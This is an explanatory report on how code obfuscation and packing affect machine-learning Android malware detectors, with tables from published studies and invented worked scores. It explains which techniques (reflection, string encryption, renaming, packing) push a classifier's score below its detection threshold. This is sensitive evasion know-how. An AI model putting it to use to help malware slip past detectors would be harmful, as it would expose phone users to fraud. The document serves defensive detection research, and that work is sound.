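# Code Obfuscation and Packing Against Learned Android Malware Detectors

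## How does a static classifier judge an Android app without running it?

Android malware detection means deciding whether an Android app is harmful. Since about 2012, researchers have treated it largely as a machine-learning problem. They collect apps they believe to be malicious or benign, extract measurable properties (features) from each, and train a classifier to sort new apps into the two classes. Most of these classifiers are static, meaning they label an app from its files without running it. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) reviewed 158 learned Android detectors and found that 82% rely on static analysis alone.

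The alternative, dynamic analysis, runs the app in a controlled environment and records what it does. Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025), in *Light up that Droid!*, point out that this is resource-intensive and works only if the phone is emulated well and the app has no code that recognises the test environment. Static analysis needs far fewer resources, but a static classifier learns only from what it can read in the files, which an app's author can change. Obfuscation rewrites code or resources to hinder analysis without changing how the app behaves. Malware can therefore keep all of its harmful behaviour and still give the classifier different evidence. How much of the evidence survives, and whether the classifier can still tell malware from honest apps, depends first on where the evidence comes from.

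### What there is to read in an APK

Developers distribute Android apps as APKs, which are ZIP archives with a fixed layout. The manifest, AndroidManifest.xml, declares the app's package name, the permissions it requests and its main components, which are the screens, background services, event receivers and shared data stores through which Android or the user can enter the app. One or more DEX files hold the bytecode compiled from Java or Kotlin. One folder holds native libraries, which contain machine code usually compiled from C or C++. Another holds resources such as images and screen layouts, and a third holds assets, which can be files of any kind. The archive also carries the developer's certificate and signature. Android checks at installation that the files match the signature, but it accepts self-issued certificates, so anyone who alters an APK can sign it again.

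The manifest is structured text and easy to parse. DEX files are binary, but widely used tools such as Androguard and Apktool turn them back into readable instructions. Native libraries need different tools. Molina-Coronado and colleagues grouped the features researchers take from these files into seven families and extracted all of them from one collection of apps, which gives an idea of how many features are involved.

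| Feature family | Read from | What one feature records | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Manifest | Whether the app declares a given permission | 683 |
| Components | Manifest | Whether a given component, hardware requirement or intent filter is present, plus a few counts | about 85,500 |
| API calls | DEX files | Whether the code calls a given library method | 66,118 |
| Opcodes | DEX files | How often one given operation follows another | 25,354 |
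| Strings | Files across the APK | Whether a given piece of text is present | 39,793 |
| File properties | The whole archive | Code size, and number of files of each type | 65,986 |
| Ad hoc features | Mostly code and certificate | Flows of sensitive data, certificate details, names of indirectly called methods | 35,387 |

An API call is a call to a ready-made method through which an app uses the phone. For example, a call to sendTextMessage() suggests that the app sends text messages. An opcode is the operation part of an instruction, without the names and values it operates on. An intent is a message sent between components or from the system to an app, and an intent filter declares which of these messages the app responds to. Malware often listens for the message sent when the phone finishes starting up.

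The figure for strings is what remained of 2,425,892 different strings after the researchers dropped the 98.5% that appeared in fewer than 1% of the apps. Much of what an APK contains is specific to one app or developer. Android fixes the names of its own permissions and library methods, and an app that altered them would stop working. Developers choose the names of their own classes and components. Variants of one malware family often share these names, so a classifier can benefit from them, but it then depends on something the malware author can easily change.

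Of the 158 detectors in Tegegn and Rubin's review, 52% use API calls and 46% use permissions. Call graphs, which record the calls between methods, appear in 18%, raw bytecode in 11% and opcodes in 9%. Many detectors combine several kinds of feature.

### Drebin, the historical model

Later detectors are most often compared with Drebin (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which was designed to run on the phone itself. It makes one pass over the manifest and the disassembled code and collects eight sets of strings. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, app components and intent filters. The other four come from the code: calls to methods that a permission protects, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that the researchers considered suspicious, and network addresses.

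Together the eight sets contained about 545,000 different strings in the researchers' data. Drebin represents an app x as a vector with one position for each string, holding 1 if the app contains that string and 0 if it does not. Training assigns each position a weight. The method is a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary that separates the malicious from the benign training apps with the widest possible margin. The score of a new app is

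f(x) = w · x + b,

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Since x contains only zeros and ones, the product w · x is just the sum of the weights of the features that the app has. Drebin flags the app when this sum exceeds a threshold t, which is the same as setting b = −t and flagging every app with a positive score.

The arithmetic also shows how each decision was reached. FakeInstaller, the largest malware family in the data, sent text messages to expensive premium numbers. Arp and colleagues listed the five features that contributed most to its detection, averaged over the family: the suspicious call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), the telephony hardware entry (0.57), the protected call sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission READ_PHONE_STATE (0.50). These add up to 3.55, of which 1.91 comes from the manifest and 1.64 from the code. If a transformation hid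 both calls from Drebin's extractor, the score would lose the 1.64, leaving 1.91 from the manifest. Whether the app then escaped detection would depend on the threshold, its other features and any new features the transformation added.

Arp and colleagues tested Drebin on 5,560 malware samples and 123,453 benign apps from August 2010 to October 2012. They trained on a random two thirds of the apps, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten such splits. Drebin detected 94% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign apps; the earlier static methods in the comparison detected between 10% and 50% at the same false-positive rate. Among the twenty largest malware families, Drebin failed to detect only Gappusin, which mainly downloads other malicious apps and so had too little in its own files that looked malicious. This limits any static method, with or without obfuscation,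 because code downloaded later is not in the APK.

These results come from apps that are now at least fourteen years old, split at random so that training and test apps came from the same period. Later tests have been less favorable. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Key of Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, rebuilt Drebin and eleven other detectors and ran them on apps from 2011 to 2020, one tenth of them malware. Drebin's F-score, a measure explained below on which 1 is perfect, was 0.722, and the best of the twelve reached 0.782. Tegegn and Rubin trained six detectors, including Drebin, on two years of apps at a time and tested them on the following two. On apps from the public archive AndroZoo, the F-scores ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. They also built a naive classifier that used only the package name, and it did about as well as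 the real detectors. A high score can therefore come from regularities in a particular collection that have little to do with what the apps do, which also matters when interpreting whether a detector keeps or loses its accuracy on obfuscated apps.

The benchmark *McNdroid* (2026) still uses Drebin-style static features, but it filters out rare and uninformative ones, reducing the number from 501,525 to 2,390.

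### Strings, graphs and images

*A Comprehensive Study of Learning-based Android Malware Detectors under Challenging Environments* (Gao, Huang et al., 2024) sorts static detectors into string-based, graph-based and image-based ones. String-based detectors, such as Drebin, check which permissions, calls and other named items occur in an app, and mostly ignore how these connect. Graph-based detectors start from the call graph. MaMaDroid, for example, replaces each method in the graph with its package or broader family, so that sendTextMessage() becomes "android.telephony" or "android". It then computes the probability that a call from one group leads to a call in another, and uses these transition probabilities as features. Image-based detectors don't extract named items. ImgDroid turns the bytes of the DEX file into the pixels of a colour picture and trains an image-recognition network on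 the result. It therefore doesn't depend on a list of calls or permissions, but any change to the bytes alters the picture. Some detectors don't fit neatly into these groups, such as those that treat opcodes or API calls as words in a text and apply language-processing methods.

### What the scores mean

A detector can miss malware or flag a harmless app, and the usual measures count these errors differently. As an illustration, the table below applies Drebin's two published rates to its whole collection, although Arp and colleagues measured them on a third of the apps at a time.

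| | Flagged as malware | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 5,560 malware samples | 5,226 true positives | 334 false negatives |
| 123,453 benign apps | 1,235 false positives | 122,218 true negatives |

The detector flags 5,226 of 5,560 malware apps, a true positive rate of 94%. It wrongly flags 1% of benign apps, which is its false positive rate, and correctly passes the other 99%, which is its true negative rate. The mean of the true positive and true negative rates is 96.5%.

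The F-score (F1) combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that are malware. In the table, precision is 5,226 out of 6,461, or 81%, because a 1% error rate on a very large number of benign apps still produces many false alarms. F1 is twice the product of the true positive rate and precision, divided by their sum, which is 0.87 here. If there were only as many benign apps as malware, the same detector with the same error rates would have an F1 of 0.96.

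Studies differ widely in how much malware they put in their test sets, which affects how to read almost any published result. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Drebin on equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. Its F1 score was 0.918 on a test set that was half malware and 0.650 on one that was a tenth malware. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, hardly changed, going from 0.917 to 0.901. But a program that labeled every app benign would have had an accuracy of 0.900 on the second test set, so accuracy is not very informative there. The mean of the true positive and true negative rates would be 50% for that program, however many benign apps the test set contained.

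### Where the labels come from

A classifier needs training apps with known labels, and hundreds of thousands of apps are too many to inspect by hand. Researchers instead send them to VirusTotal, which scans each file with dozens of anti-malware products, and label each app by how many products flag it. The labeling rule varies by study. Arp and colleagues called an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it, then removed adware. Liu and colleagues required at least four alerts for malware, and Molina-Coronado and colleagues required at least seven. Both studies counted an app as benign only if it had no alerts and discarded the rest, so an app with five alerts is labeled malware in Liu's dataset but excluded from Molina-Coronado's.

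Discarding the doubtful cases gives cleaner labels, but it also removes apps on which commercial products disagree. Those apps are likely to be harder to classify, so the test is easier than the task a detector faces in use. The labels also come from other detectors' results. Drebin found 94% of the malware that at least two of ten products already detected, and malware that none of them detected would have counted as benign. If some of the products flag apps because they are obfuscated, their mistakes pass into the labels and then into the classifier.

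### Obfuscation, packing and adversarial examples

Obfuscation makes code harder for both human analysts and programs to follow by replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones, inserting code that does nothing, encrypting text, or rerouting calls. According to Gao and colleagues, its original purpose was to protect the intellectual property of legitimate developers. Android developers have a particular reason to use it because their apps are easy to take apart, alter and repackage, and Molina-Coronado and colleagues note that obfuscation is more common on Android than in programs for ordinary PCs. Repackaging is also one way malware spreads. FakeInstaller, for example, hid its code inside altered copies of popular apps. Obfuscation makes such copies harder to produce, but malware authors often use the same techniques to hide malicious code.

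Packing stores the app's real code in compressed or encrypted form, with a routine that restores it in memory when the app runs. Molina-Coronado and colleagues reasonably count it as a form of obfuscation, but it poses a different problem for a static classifier than renaming or inserting junk code does. Those techniques leave the app's instructions in the DEX file in some altered form, while packing may leave the instructions that matter unreadable or absent from the file.

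An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a given model misclassify it. Researchers first studied them in image recognition, where the attacker may change any pixel as long as the picture still looks the same. In *Android HIV*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) explain why apps are harder to alter: the malware must still do what it did before, and the change must be possible in a working APK, not just in the numbers the model receives. To evade MaMaDroid, they added API calls to the malware's code, using a model's output to choose which ones.

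An adversarial example differs from obfuscation in how the app's author chooses the change. An added call that does nothing useful is ordinary junk code if a tool inserts it regardless of what will analyze the app, but it is part of an adversarial example if the author picked it because it lowers a particular model's score. Someone who knows the weights of a linear model such as Drebin can add features with negative weights. An obfuscator doesn't use the weights, and its changes can raise the score as well as lower it, because Drebin's features include some of the calls that encryption and late loading of code require, such as Cipher.getInstance(). Arp and colleagues included those calls because they conceded that reflection (calling a method through its name held as data) and encrypted bytecode could defeat their analysis, and they wanted Drebin at least to detect signs that an app was running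 code it could not read.

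## What does each obfuscation technique change in the features a classifier reads?

The effect of obfuscation on a classifier's score depends on which features the tool removes, adds or leaves alone. A tool can change the developer's class names, the text in the code and the order of the instructions. It can't rename Android's permissions and system methods, but it can move a system method's name to a place where the classifier's extractor, the program that turns an APK into features, doesn't look.

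Researchers mostly study five techniques that leave the app's code in the DEX file: renaming, string encryption, reflection, call indirection and junk code. Packing and native code are a separate problem because they can move the code out of that file.

### Renaming

A DEX file stores the names the developer gave to the app's classes, methods and fields, and these often reveal what the code does. For example, programmers commonly add "Activity" to the name of every class that implements a screen. Renaming replaces such names with meaningless ones. The app still works as long as every mention of a name changes in the same way. *Obfuscapk* (Aonzo, Georgiu et al., 2020), which presents an open-source obfuscator of the same name, explains that the manifest must also change if the name belongs to a component. Methods such as onCreate() and onPause() must keep their names because Android itself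 calls them by name when a screen opens or loses focus.

Renaming replaces the component names and the names of the app's own methods in the feature vector with new names that no training app contained, so a classifier has no weight for them. Permissions, system API calls and readable text stay the same. As small side effects, renaming also changes custom permissions whose names depend on the class that declares them, and it alters the order in which an extractor processes the methods, which shifts some opcode counts.

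Honest developers routinely rename code. Once a developer turns on optimization, R8, the optimizer in the standard Android build tools, renames, moves and removes classes, fields and methods (Android Developers, *About keep rules*). R8 starts from the components in the manifest, follows every call it can find and deletes code it never reaches (Android Developers, *Add keep rules*). It can therefore also remove API calls from the feature vector if they occur only in an unused part of a library. A classifier that relies on class names loses information about ordinary optimized apps as well as malware.

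### String encryption

String encryption replaces readable text in the code with encrypted text and adds a routine that decrypts each piece when the app needs it. This removes web addresses, server names, commands and button labels from the string features. Permissions, components and almost all API calls remain.

The features that encryption adds to an app depend on the obfuscation tool. If the tool's decryption routine uses Android's cryptography library, the app gains calls such as Cipher.getInstance(), which Drebin counts as suspicious. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) examined DexGuard, a commercial obfuscator for protecting legitimate apps. Its string encryption tended to remove web addresses from Drebin's features but added no suspicious calls, because DexGuard's decryption routines are not part of the system API.

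The encrypted text can also serve as a feature if the key is fixed, because a given web address then always turns into the same string, which a classifier can learn from earlier malware. Using a new key for each app prevents this. Aonzo and colleagues write that Obfuscapk generates a random key each time it starts, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues, who inspected the code, report a key hardcoded in Obfuscapk and in DroidChameleon, another open-source tool, and say that the same input always gave the same output. Results obtained with a fixed key may not carry over to a tool that changes it.

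### Reflection

Java reflection lets a program look up a class and one of its methods by name, then call that method. An obfuscator can use reflection to replace a direct call. The instruction that named sendTextMessage() disappears, and general-purpose calls such as Class.forName(), getDeclaredMethod() and invoke() take its place. These are the same whichever method the app calls. The method's name is still in the file as a string, but if the tool encrypts that string, the name is no longer readable anywhere in the code.

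Reflection may remove an API call from the feature vector, but it adds reflection calls and usually a few new strings. The declared permissions and components stay the same. An extractor that counts only direct calls misses the hidden method, while one that searches the file for known names may still find it if the name is not encrypted. Demontis and colleagues expected most of Drebin's features to survive DexGuard's reflection because DexGuard did not encrypt the names of system methods.

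The effect also depends on which calls the tool rewrites. Obfuscapk's basic version redirects calls to the app's own methods but not calls to Android, so it changes the call graph but leaves the system API features mostly unchanged. The advanced version redirects calls to sensitive Android methods, the same calls that malware classifiers check for.

Like a static classifier, R8 cannot determine which method a reflective call will reach, so it may rename or delete that method and make the app crash. To prevent this, developers have to write rules specifying what R8 should keep. Reflection is evidently common enough in benign apps for Google to document the problem.

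The loss can be severe for a detector that depends on API calls. *VOLTRON* (2025) tested a graph-based detector of the same name on apps obfuscated in several ways with a tool called AVPass. The detector's F1 was 95.99% after variable encryption, 72.13% after string encryption and 8.97% after reflection, when it found fewer than 5% of the malicious apps.

### Call indirection

Call indirection replaces a direct call from method A to method B with a call from A to a new method C, which then calls B. This removes the direct link from A to B in the call graph and adds new methods and call instructions to the code. The system API call remains but moves to a different method, and the manifest and strings do not change.

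A classifier that only checks whether an app calls sendTextMessage() should therefore be unaffected, but one that models the links between calls may not be. MaMaDroid's features are the probabilities that a call from one group of methods leads to another group. Suppose, as an invented example, that an app's own methods make ten calls, six to each other and four to Android's telephony package. The probability that a call from the app's own code goes to telephony is 4/10, or 0.40. If a tool puts an extra method in front of each of the four telephony calls, the app's own code makes fourteen calls, of which four still go to telephony. The probability falls to 0.29, even though the app sends the same text messages.

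Indirection also hampers analyses that trace sensitive data through an app. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that the most affected features included the data flow from Cursor.getString, which reads text from a database query, to Log.i, which writes to the phone's log.

### Junk code and reordering

The simplest junk code is the nop, an instruction that does nothing. Tools also insert jumps to useless code and back, or calculations followed by a branch that the app never takes. Reordering inverts the condition of a branch and swaps the blocks that follow it. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (2026) lists a more thorough change, control-flow flattening, which puts the pieces of a method into one loop and uses a variable to decide which piece runs next.

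These changes mainly affect opcode features and leave permissions, components, API calls and strings as they were. If a method contains the operations A, B, C in that order, an extractor counts the pairs AB and BC. Inserting one nop after A replaces the pair AB with A–nop and nop–B. A tool that scatters such instructions over every method changes most of the counts in the vector and makes the file larger.

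Image-based detectors take the bytes directly as input, so obfuscation should make them less accurate too. *DMLDroid* (Doan, Tien and colleagues, 2025) trained separate classifiers on three kinds of feature, using 16,691 apps, and obfuscated the test apps with Obfuscapk. The F1 score of the classifier that used an image of the DEX file fell from 96.50% to 92.38% after junk code, reordering and call indirection. The classifier that used permissions and intents hardly changed, detecting 97.89% of the original malware and 97.68% after renaming, code changes and encryption were applied together.

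Doan and colleagues' third classifier used sequences of API calls and also held up. They say this is because obfuscation cannot alter calls defined by the system, but that claim is too general because they did not test reflection, the technique most likely to hide those calls. *VOLTRON* gives an idea of what happens when reflection is included.

### A worked score

An invented SMS fraud app shows how these changes affect the score from a linear classifier such as Drebin. The app has four features with positive weights: the permission to send text messages (0.9), the API call that sends them (1.1), the web address of the criminals' server (0.6) and a component name that earlier variants of the malware also used (0.4). Its score is 3.0, and the classifier flags any app that scores above 1.5. The use of reflection has a weight of 0.3. If the method's name were also encrypted, reflection would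 hide the API call completely, and the score would fall to 2.2, which is still high enough for the app to be flagged.

| Feature | Original app | After renaming | Plus string encryption | Plus reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| API call | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Web address | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Component name | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of reflection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
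| **Score** | **3.0** | **2.6** | **2.0** | **1.2** |

The classifier misses the fully obfuscated app, although the app still declares the permission and sends the messages. In this example, the app needs all three techniques to evade the classifier, since the three possible pairs leave scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6. Call indirection and junk code would leave the score at 3.0, because none of the four features depends on instruction order or on the links between methods.

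Now suppose the classifier had learned a weight of 0.8 for reflection instead of 0.3. The obfuscated app would score 1.7, still above the threshold, but every benign app that uses reflection would also gain 0.8. A benign app that scores 0.9 on its other features would reach 1.7, and the classifier would flag it. A training set in which malware uses reflection much more often than benign apps do tends to produce a high weight. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (2018) reports that advanced obfuscation techniques, taken as a group, were much rarer in benign apps than in malware, but this may not be true of reflection alone.

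In an experiment with real apps, reflection did not hide the most important feature, contrary to the example's assumption. Demontis and colleagues ran about 1,500 malware samples through seven DexGuard settings, one of which combined renaming, string encryption and reflection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detection rate never fell below 90%. The manifest features survived almost intact, and so did most of the system API calls. If the API call in the example had stayed readable, the obfuscated app would have scored 2.3. The experiment dates from 2017, though, and some of its malware also occurred in the collection that supplied the training apps, which makes detection easier.

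Demontis and colleagues also proposed limiting the size of each weight, so that the classifier has to spread its evidence over many features. Changing one feature could lower the score of their standard Drebin classifier by about 2.5 on average in the worst case, compared with about 0.5 with the limit. In the invented example, the same total of 3.0 might come from twenty features worth 0.15 each. If twelve of them were permissions, intent filters and other manifest entries that the three techniques leave alone, they would contribute 1.8 and the app would still be flagged. Spreading the weights helps only if enough features survive. Four equal weights of 0.75 would do worse than the original ones, because the permission alone would then contribute only 0.75.

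### How many features survive

In a study first posted in October 2023, Molina-Coronado and colleagues measured these effects for all five techniques and the seven feature families described earlier. They took apps from the AndroZoo archive and discarded any that APKiD, a program that recognizes traces of obfuscation, marked as suspicious. They applied each technique with three open-source tools, Obfuscapk, DroidChameleon and AAMO, in their default settings.

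The tools often failed. DroidChameleon could not rename anything and AAMO could not produce a working package with encryption, which left thirteen of the fifteen combinations of tool and technique. Obfuscapk succeeded on about 85% of the apps on average, DroidChameleon on 55% and AAMO on 28%. The final dataset had 4,749 benign and 4,067 malicious apps, each of which at least one combination could handle. The researchers trained on 2,556 of these and tested on the other 6,260 and their obfuscated versions. An app went into the test set if, for at least one technique, every working tool could process it. This keeps obfuscated apps out of the training data, but the tools failed more often on the training apps, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

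The first measure was feature persistence, the share of an app's features that obfuscation leaves unchanged. For features that are either present or absent, Molina-Coronado and colleagues describe it as the number of features that both versions have, divided by the number that at least one of them has. Adding a feature therefore lowers persistence just as removing one does. For counts, all changes are treated equally, whether an opcode pair occurs once more or ten times more. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the tools.

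| Feature family | Renaming | Junk code and reordering | Call indirection | Reflection | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.972–1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.799–1.0 | 1.0 |
| Components | 0.219–0.999 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| API calls | 0.480–0.717 | 1.0 | 0.489–0.718 | 0.407–0.985 | 0.994–0.999 |
| Opcodes | 0.985–0.993 | 0.107–0.269 | 0.832–0.970 | 0.826–0.979 | 0.959–0.982 |
| Strings | 0.995–1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.897–1.0 | 0.009–0.028 |
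| File properties | 0.895–0.993 | 0.803–0.987 | 0.791–0.983 | 0.845–0.987 | 0.923–0.926 |
| Ad hoc features | 0.923–0.942 | 0.345–0.655 | 0.409–0.667 | 0.850–0.888 | 0.920–0.922 |

In most cases, a large share of the features stayed unchanged. Averaged over all techniques and tools, every feature family kept at least 72% of its features. The two clearest losses were in the features that the techniques target. Encryption left 2.8% of the string features unchanged with Obfuscapk and 0.9% with DroidChameleon, and junk code left between 11% and 27% of the opcode features unchanged.

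Reflection doesn't change the manifest, so the figure of 0.799 for permissions under reflection looks odd. Molina-Coronado and colleagues explain that reflection can hide calls to methods that need a permission, which would affect permissions inferred from the code but not the ones the app declares.

### Why the tools differ

Two tools can apply the same technique with very different results. The difference is largest for API calls under reflection, where Obfuscapk left 0.985 of the features unchanged and DroidChameleon only 0.407. Obfuscapk checks carefully which calls it can safely redirect, while DroidChameleon rewrites every call whose package name starts with a prefix on a fixed list, so it redirects many more calls to system methods. The choice of calls cannot be the whole explanation, though, because only 0.487 of the API features survived AAMO, which Molina-Coronado and colleagues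 describe as being as careful as Obfuscapk.

Renaming shows a similar gap between the two tools. By default, Obfuscapk treats every file in the APK as a candidate for renaming, including the copies of Android and Java library code that many apps carry, and component persistence was 0.219. AAMO tries to leave library code alone, and component persistence was 0.999. Its check is incomplete, though, because it exempts names that begin with "android" but not those that begin with "com.android". Both tools can therefore rename library code, so renaming lowered the persistence of API features with both, even though in principle it leaves system API calls alone.

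Changing library code may also break the app. Aonzo and colleagues tested how often Obfuscapk breaks apps, using 1,000 of the most installed free apps on Google Play. They obfuscated each app, installed it on a real phone and sent it 1,024 random taps and other events. If the obfuscated version crashed, they repeated the same events on the original. Of the 986 apps whose originals worked, 817 (83%) still installed and ran without crashing after obfuscation. They call this an upper bound because random events do not exercise all of an app. A classifier's error on an obfuscated sample that no longer runs matters little in practice, and counting such samples makes obfuscation look more useful to malware authors than it is.

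### Why surviving features do not guarantee stable predictions

Persistence counts all features equally, but a classifier gives them different weights. Suppose the invented fraud app has 500 features, 496 of them with weights close to zero. Obfuscation removes three of the other four and adds the reflection feature. The two versions share 497 features out of 501, a persistence of 0.992, but the score falls from 3.0 to 1.2.

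Molina-Coronado and colleagues therefore also measured how obfuscation changed the predictions. For each feature family, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on unobfuscated apps only. They then ran it on the original and obfuscated versions of each test app and computed the prediction overlap, which they call insensitivity. A value of 1.0 means obfuscation changed no decisions. The second column shows each classifier's performance on unobfuscated apps, measured as the mean of its true positive and true negative rates.

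| Feature family | Mean accuracy, unobfuscated | Renaming | Junk code and reordering | Call indirection | Reflection | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.855 | 0.986–1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.674–1.0 | 1.0 |
| Components | 0.825 | 0.506–1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| API calls | 0.923 | 0.986–0.992 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.305–0.998 | 1.0 |
| Opcodes | 0.816 | 0.950–0.964 | 0.087–0.446 | 0.899–0.963 | 0.893–0.954 | 0.923–0.940 |
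| Strings | 0.912 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.078–0.296 |
| File properties | 0.534 | 0.027–0.805 | 0.013–0.384 | 0.013–0.380 | 0.025–0.575 | 0.030–0.091 |
| Ad hoc features | 0.812 | 0.624–0.813 | 0.012–0.706 | 0.415–0.751 | 0.238–0.621 | 0.720–0.741 |

The large losses in the first table mostly carry over. Encryption disrupted the string classifier, and junk code disrupted the opcode classifier. For API calls under reflection, the overlap was 0.946 with Obfuscapk and 0.305 with DroidChameleon. A study that used only Obfuscapk could therefore have concluded that reflection is nearly harmless, and one that used only DroidChameleon that it is very damaging.

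Reflection changed only 11% to 15% of the ad hoc features, but their overlap was 0.621 at best. The features that changed were evidently among those the classifier depended on most. Some instability is unrelated to lost evidence. File properties persisted well, averaging 0.907, but had the lowest overlap of all. The classifier that used them was barely better than chance on unobfuscated apps, so small changes were enough to alter its decisions.

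Predictions can also stay the same when feature persistence is low. Call indirection with Obfuscapk left only 0.493 of the API features unchanged, but no prediction changed. The tool places its extra methods in the class files of the original callers, and when those classes belong to the Android framework, the extractor counts the methods as new API features, which lowers persistence. A classifier trained on unobfuscated apps has probably never seen the new names, so they have no influence, and the original API calls are still present. These figures, and those for AAMO's reflection (persistence 0.487, overlap 0.998), contradict the claim by Molina-Coronado and colleagues that high prediction overlap implies high persistence. They support the weaker claim that overlap is the better indicator of robustness.

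A classifier that wrongly labels a malicious app benign both before and after obfuscation still counts as perfectly stable under the overlap measure. Overlap also doesn't show whether changed decisions went from malicious to benign or the other way, so it needs to be read together with true and false positive rates.

### A detector built from the stable features

Molina-Coronado and colleagues kept only the feature families that reached a minimum value for both mean accuracy on unobfuscated apps and average prediction overlap. A minimum of 0.9 left only API calls. Lowering it to 0.85 added permissions and strings, and 0.8 also added components and opcodes. From each large family they kept the 2,000 most informative features, so the 0.85 combination had 4,683 features, including all 683 permissions. They trained a random forest on the unobfuscated training apps for each combination, then compared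 the 0.85 one with Drebin and RevealDroid. RevealDroid uses counts of API calls, calls in native code and the names of reflectively called methods that it can recover.

| Detector | TPR, original | FPR, original | Mean accuracy, original | TPR, obfuscated | FPR, obfuscated | Mean accuracy, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls only | 0.928 | 0.081 | 0.923 | 0.858 | 0.060 | 0.898 |
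| Permissions, API calls, strings | 0.920 | 0.065 | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.044 | 0.922 |
| The same plus components and opcodes | 0.923 | 0.068 | 0.927 | 0.889 | 0.056 | 0.916 |
| Drebin | 0.914 | 0.103 | 0.905 | 0.876 | 0.088 | 0.893 |
| RevealDroid | 0.856 | 0.117 | 0.869 | 0.832 | 0.120 | 0.856 |

(TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate.)

Mean accuracy fell only from 0.927 to 0.922 with permissions, API calls and strings together. These three feature families fail under different techniques, so when encryption removes the strings, the permissions and API calls remain. Adding components and opcodes brought no further gain.

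Mean accuracy changed little because two larger changes partly cancelled out. The detector missed 11.1% of the obfuscated malware, up from 8.0% of the original malware, but it wrongly flagged fewer benign apps, 4.4% instead of 6.5%. Obfuscation made both kinds of app more likely to be classified as benign. The false positive rate is still high for practical use. If one in ten obfuscated apps were malicious, only about 69% of the apps the detector flagged would be malware.

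The new detector beat Drebin and RevealDroid on both original and obfuscated apps. Its lead over Drebin was 2.2 percentage points on the original apps and 2.9 on the obfuscated ones, so most of it existed before obfuscation. RevealDroid was the most robust in the sense that its true positive rate fell least, by 2.4 points compared with 3.1 for the new detector and 3.8 for Drebin, but it started from a much lower level.

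The comparison also favors the new detector. The researchers trained without obfuscated apps, but they chose the feature families by looking at how predictions changed on the same obfuscated apps they later used for the final test. Drebin and RevealDroid had no such advantage. The effect is probably small, since there were only seven families to choose from. The result also depends on the mixture of techniques. About a third of the obfuscated test apps had gone through encryption and about a fifth through reflection. A collection with more reflection would probably have lowered accuracy more, since reflection was the main reason the detector based on API calls alone lost accuracy.

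Molina-Coronado and colleagues say that the main limitation of their study is that they applied each technique separately. Malware authors can combine techniques, and the order matters because a technique can't act on what an earlier one has hidden. Testing every combination of techniques and tools would have been impractical. Combinations could matter for the fraud app in the worked score, which stayed well above the threshold under each technique alone. But a combination doesn't always harm a classifier more than its parts do. In the test by Doan and colleagues, the picture-based classifier was harmed less by code changes, renaming and encryption together than by code changes alone, possibly because encryption leaves patterns in the bytes that help to identify malware.

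Packing was left for future work. The three tools use no randomness except in junk code, so two apps that share a class name still share one after the same tool renames it. A tool that randomized its output would break these links between variants of a malware family. Liu and colleagues, who tested whole detectors, also concluded that the damage depends on how much a technique changes the features a particular detector uses.

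## What do packers and native code hide from static analysis?

Packing hides more than the five techniques above do, because it leaves little more than a small loader in the DEX file. Native code is also hidden, even without encryption, because most feature extractors don't analyze it. Malformed APKs instead cause the extractor to fail.

### How a packed app starts

*Things You May Not Know About Android (Un)Packers* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes how packers usually move an app's Java code, and often its native code, into binary resource files. They leave a dummy component in the DEX file that only starts the unpacking. Packers such as Ijiami, Qihoo and Tencent wrap the whole app in their own class, with a method that Android calls before the app's own code starts. This method checks the phone's processor type, loads native libraries, restores the original code in memory and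 passes control to it.

Commercial packers are usually online services. According to *What Did You Pack in My App?* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a developer uploads an APK, downloads the packed version and signs it again, so the certificate features still describe the developer. When the app starts, the packer's code first checks that nobody has altered the files and that the app isn't running in an emulator or under a debugger. These checks hinder dynamic analysis, which would otherwise be the obvious way to deal with packing.

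Android has to read the manifest before any of the app's code can run, so the packer can't encrypt it. The declared permissions and components remain visible. Only event receivers can be missing from the manifest, because the app can also register them from its code. The API calls, opcode counts, call graph and readable text that an extractor finds in the DEX file come from the packer's loader. The DEX file also shrinks, and one or more large unreadable files appear.

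Packing lowers the linear classifier's score for the invented SMS fraud app in the worked example from 3.0 to 1.3, below the threshold of 1.5. The app's permission (0.9) and component name (0.4) remain visible, but the API call and the web address disappear. Without packing, the same result required renaming, string encryption and reflection together. If the loader uses reflection, the score rises by 0.3 to 1.6 and the classifier flags the app, but every benign app with the same loader also gains 0.3.

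### What packers add to the files

Packing can also add features to the manifest, which the simpler techniques mostly leave unchanged. Duan and colleagues found through static analysis that the Tencent packer added six permission requests, including READ_PHONE_STATE, and sent device identifiers to Tencent's servers. Tencent did not reply when asked to confirm this. Dong and colleagues found that the 2020 and 2022 versions of the Baidu packer added permissions, including those to read the phone's state, use the internet and start when the phone does. None of these is necessary for unpacking an app.

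A harmless app could gain a feature typical of malware, such as the READ_PHONE_STATE permission, because its developer chose a particular packing service. That permission was one of the five features that contributed most to the Drebin classifier's detection of the FakeInstaller family. Some packers also add their own components.

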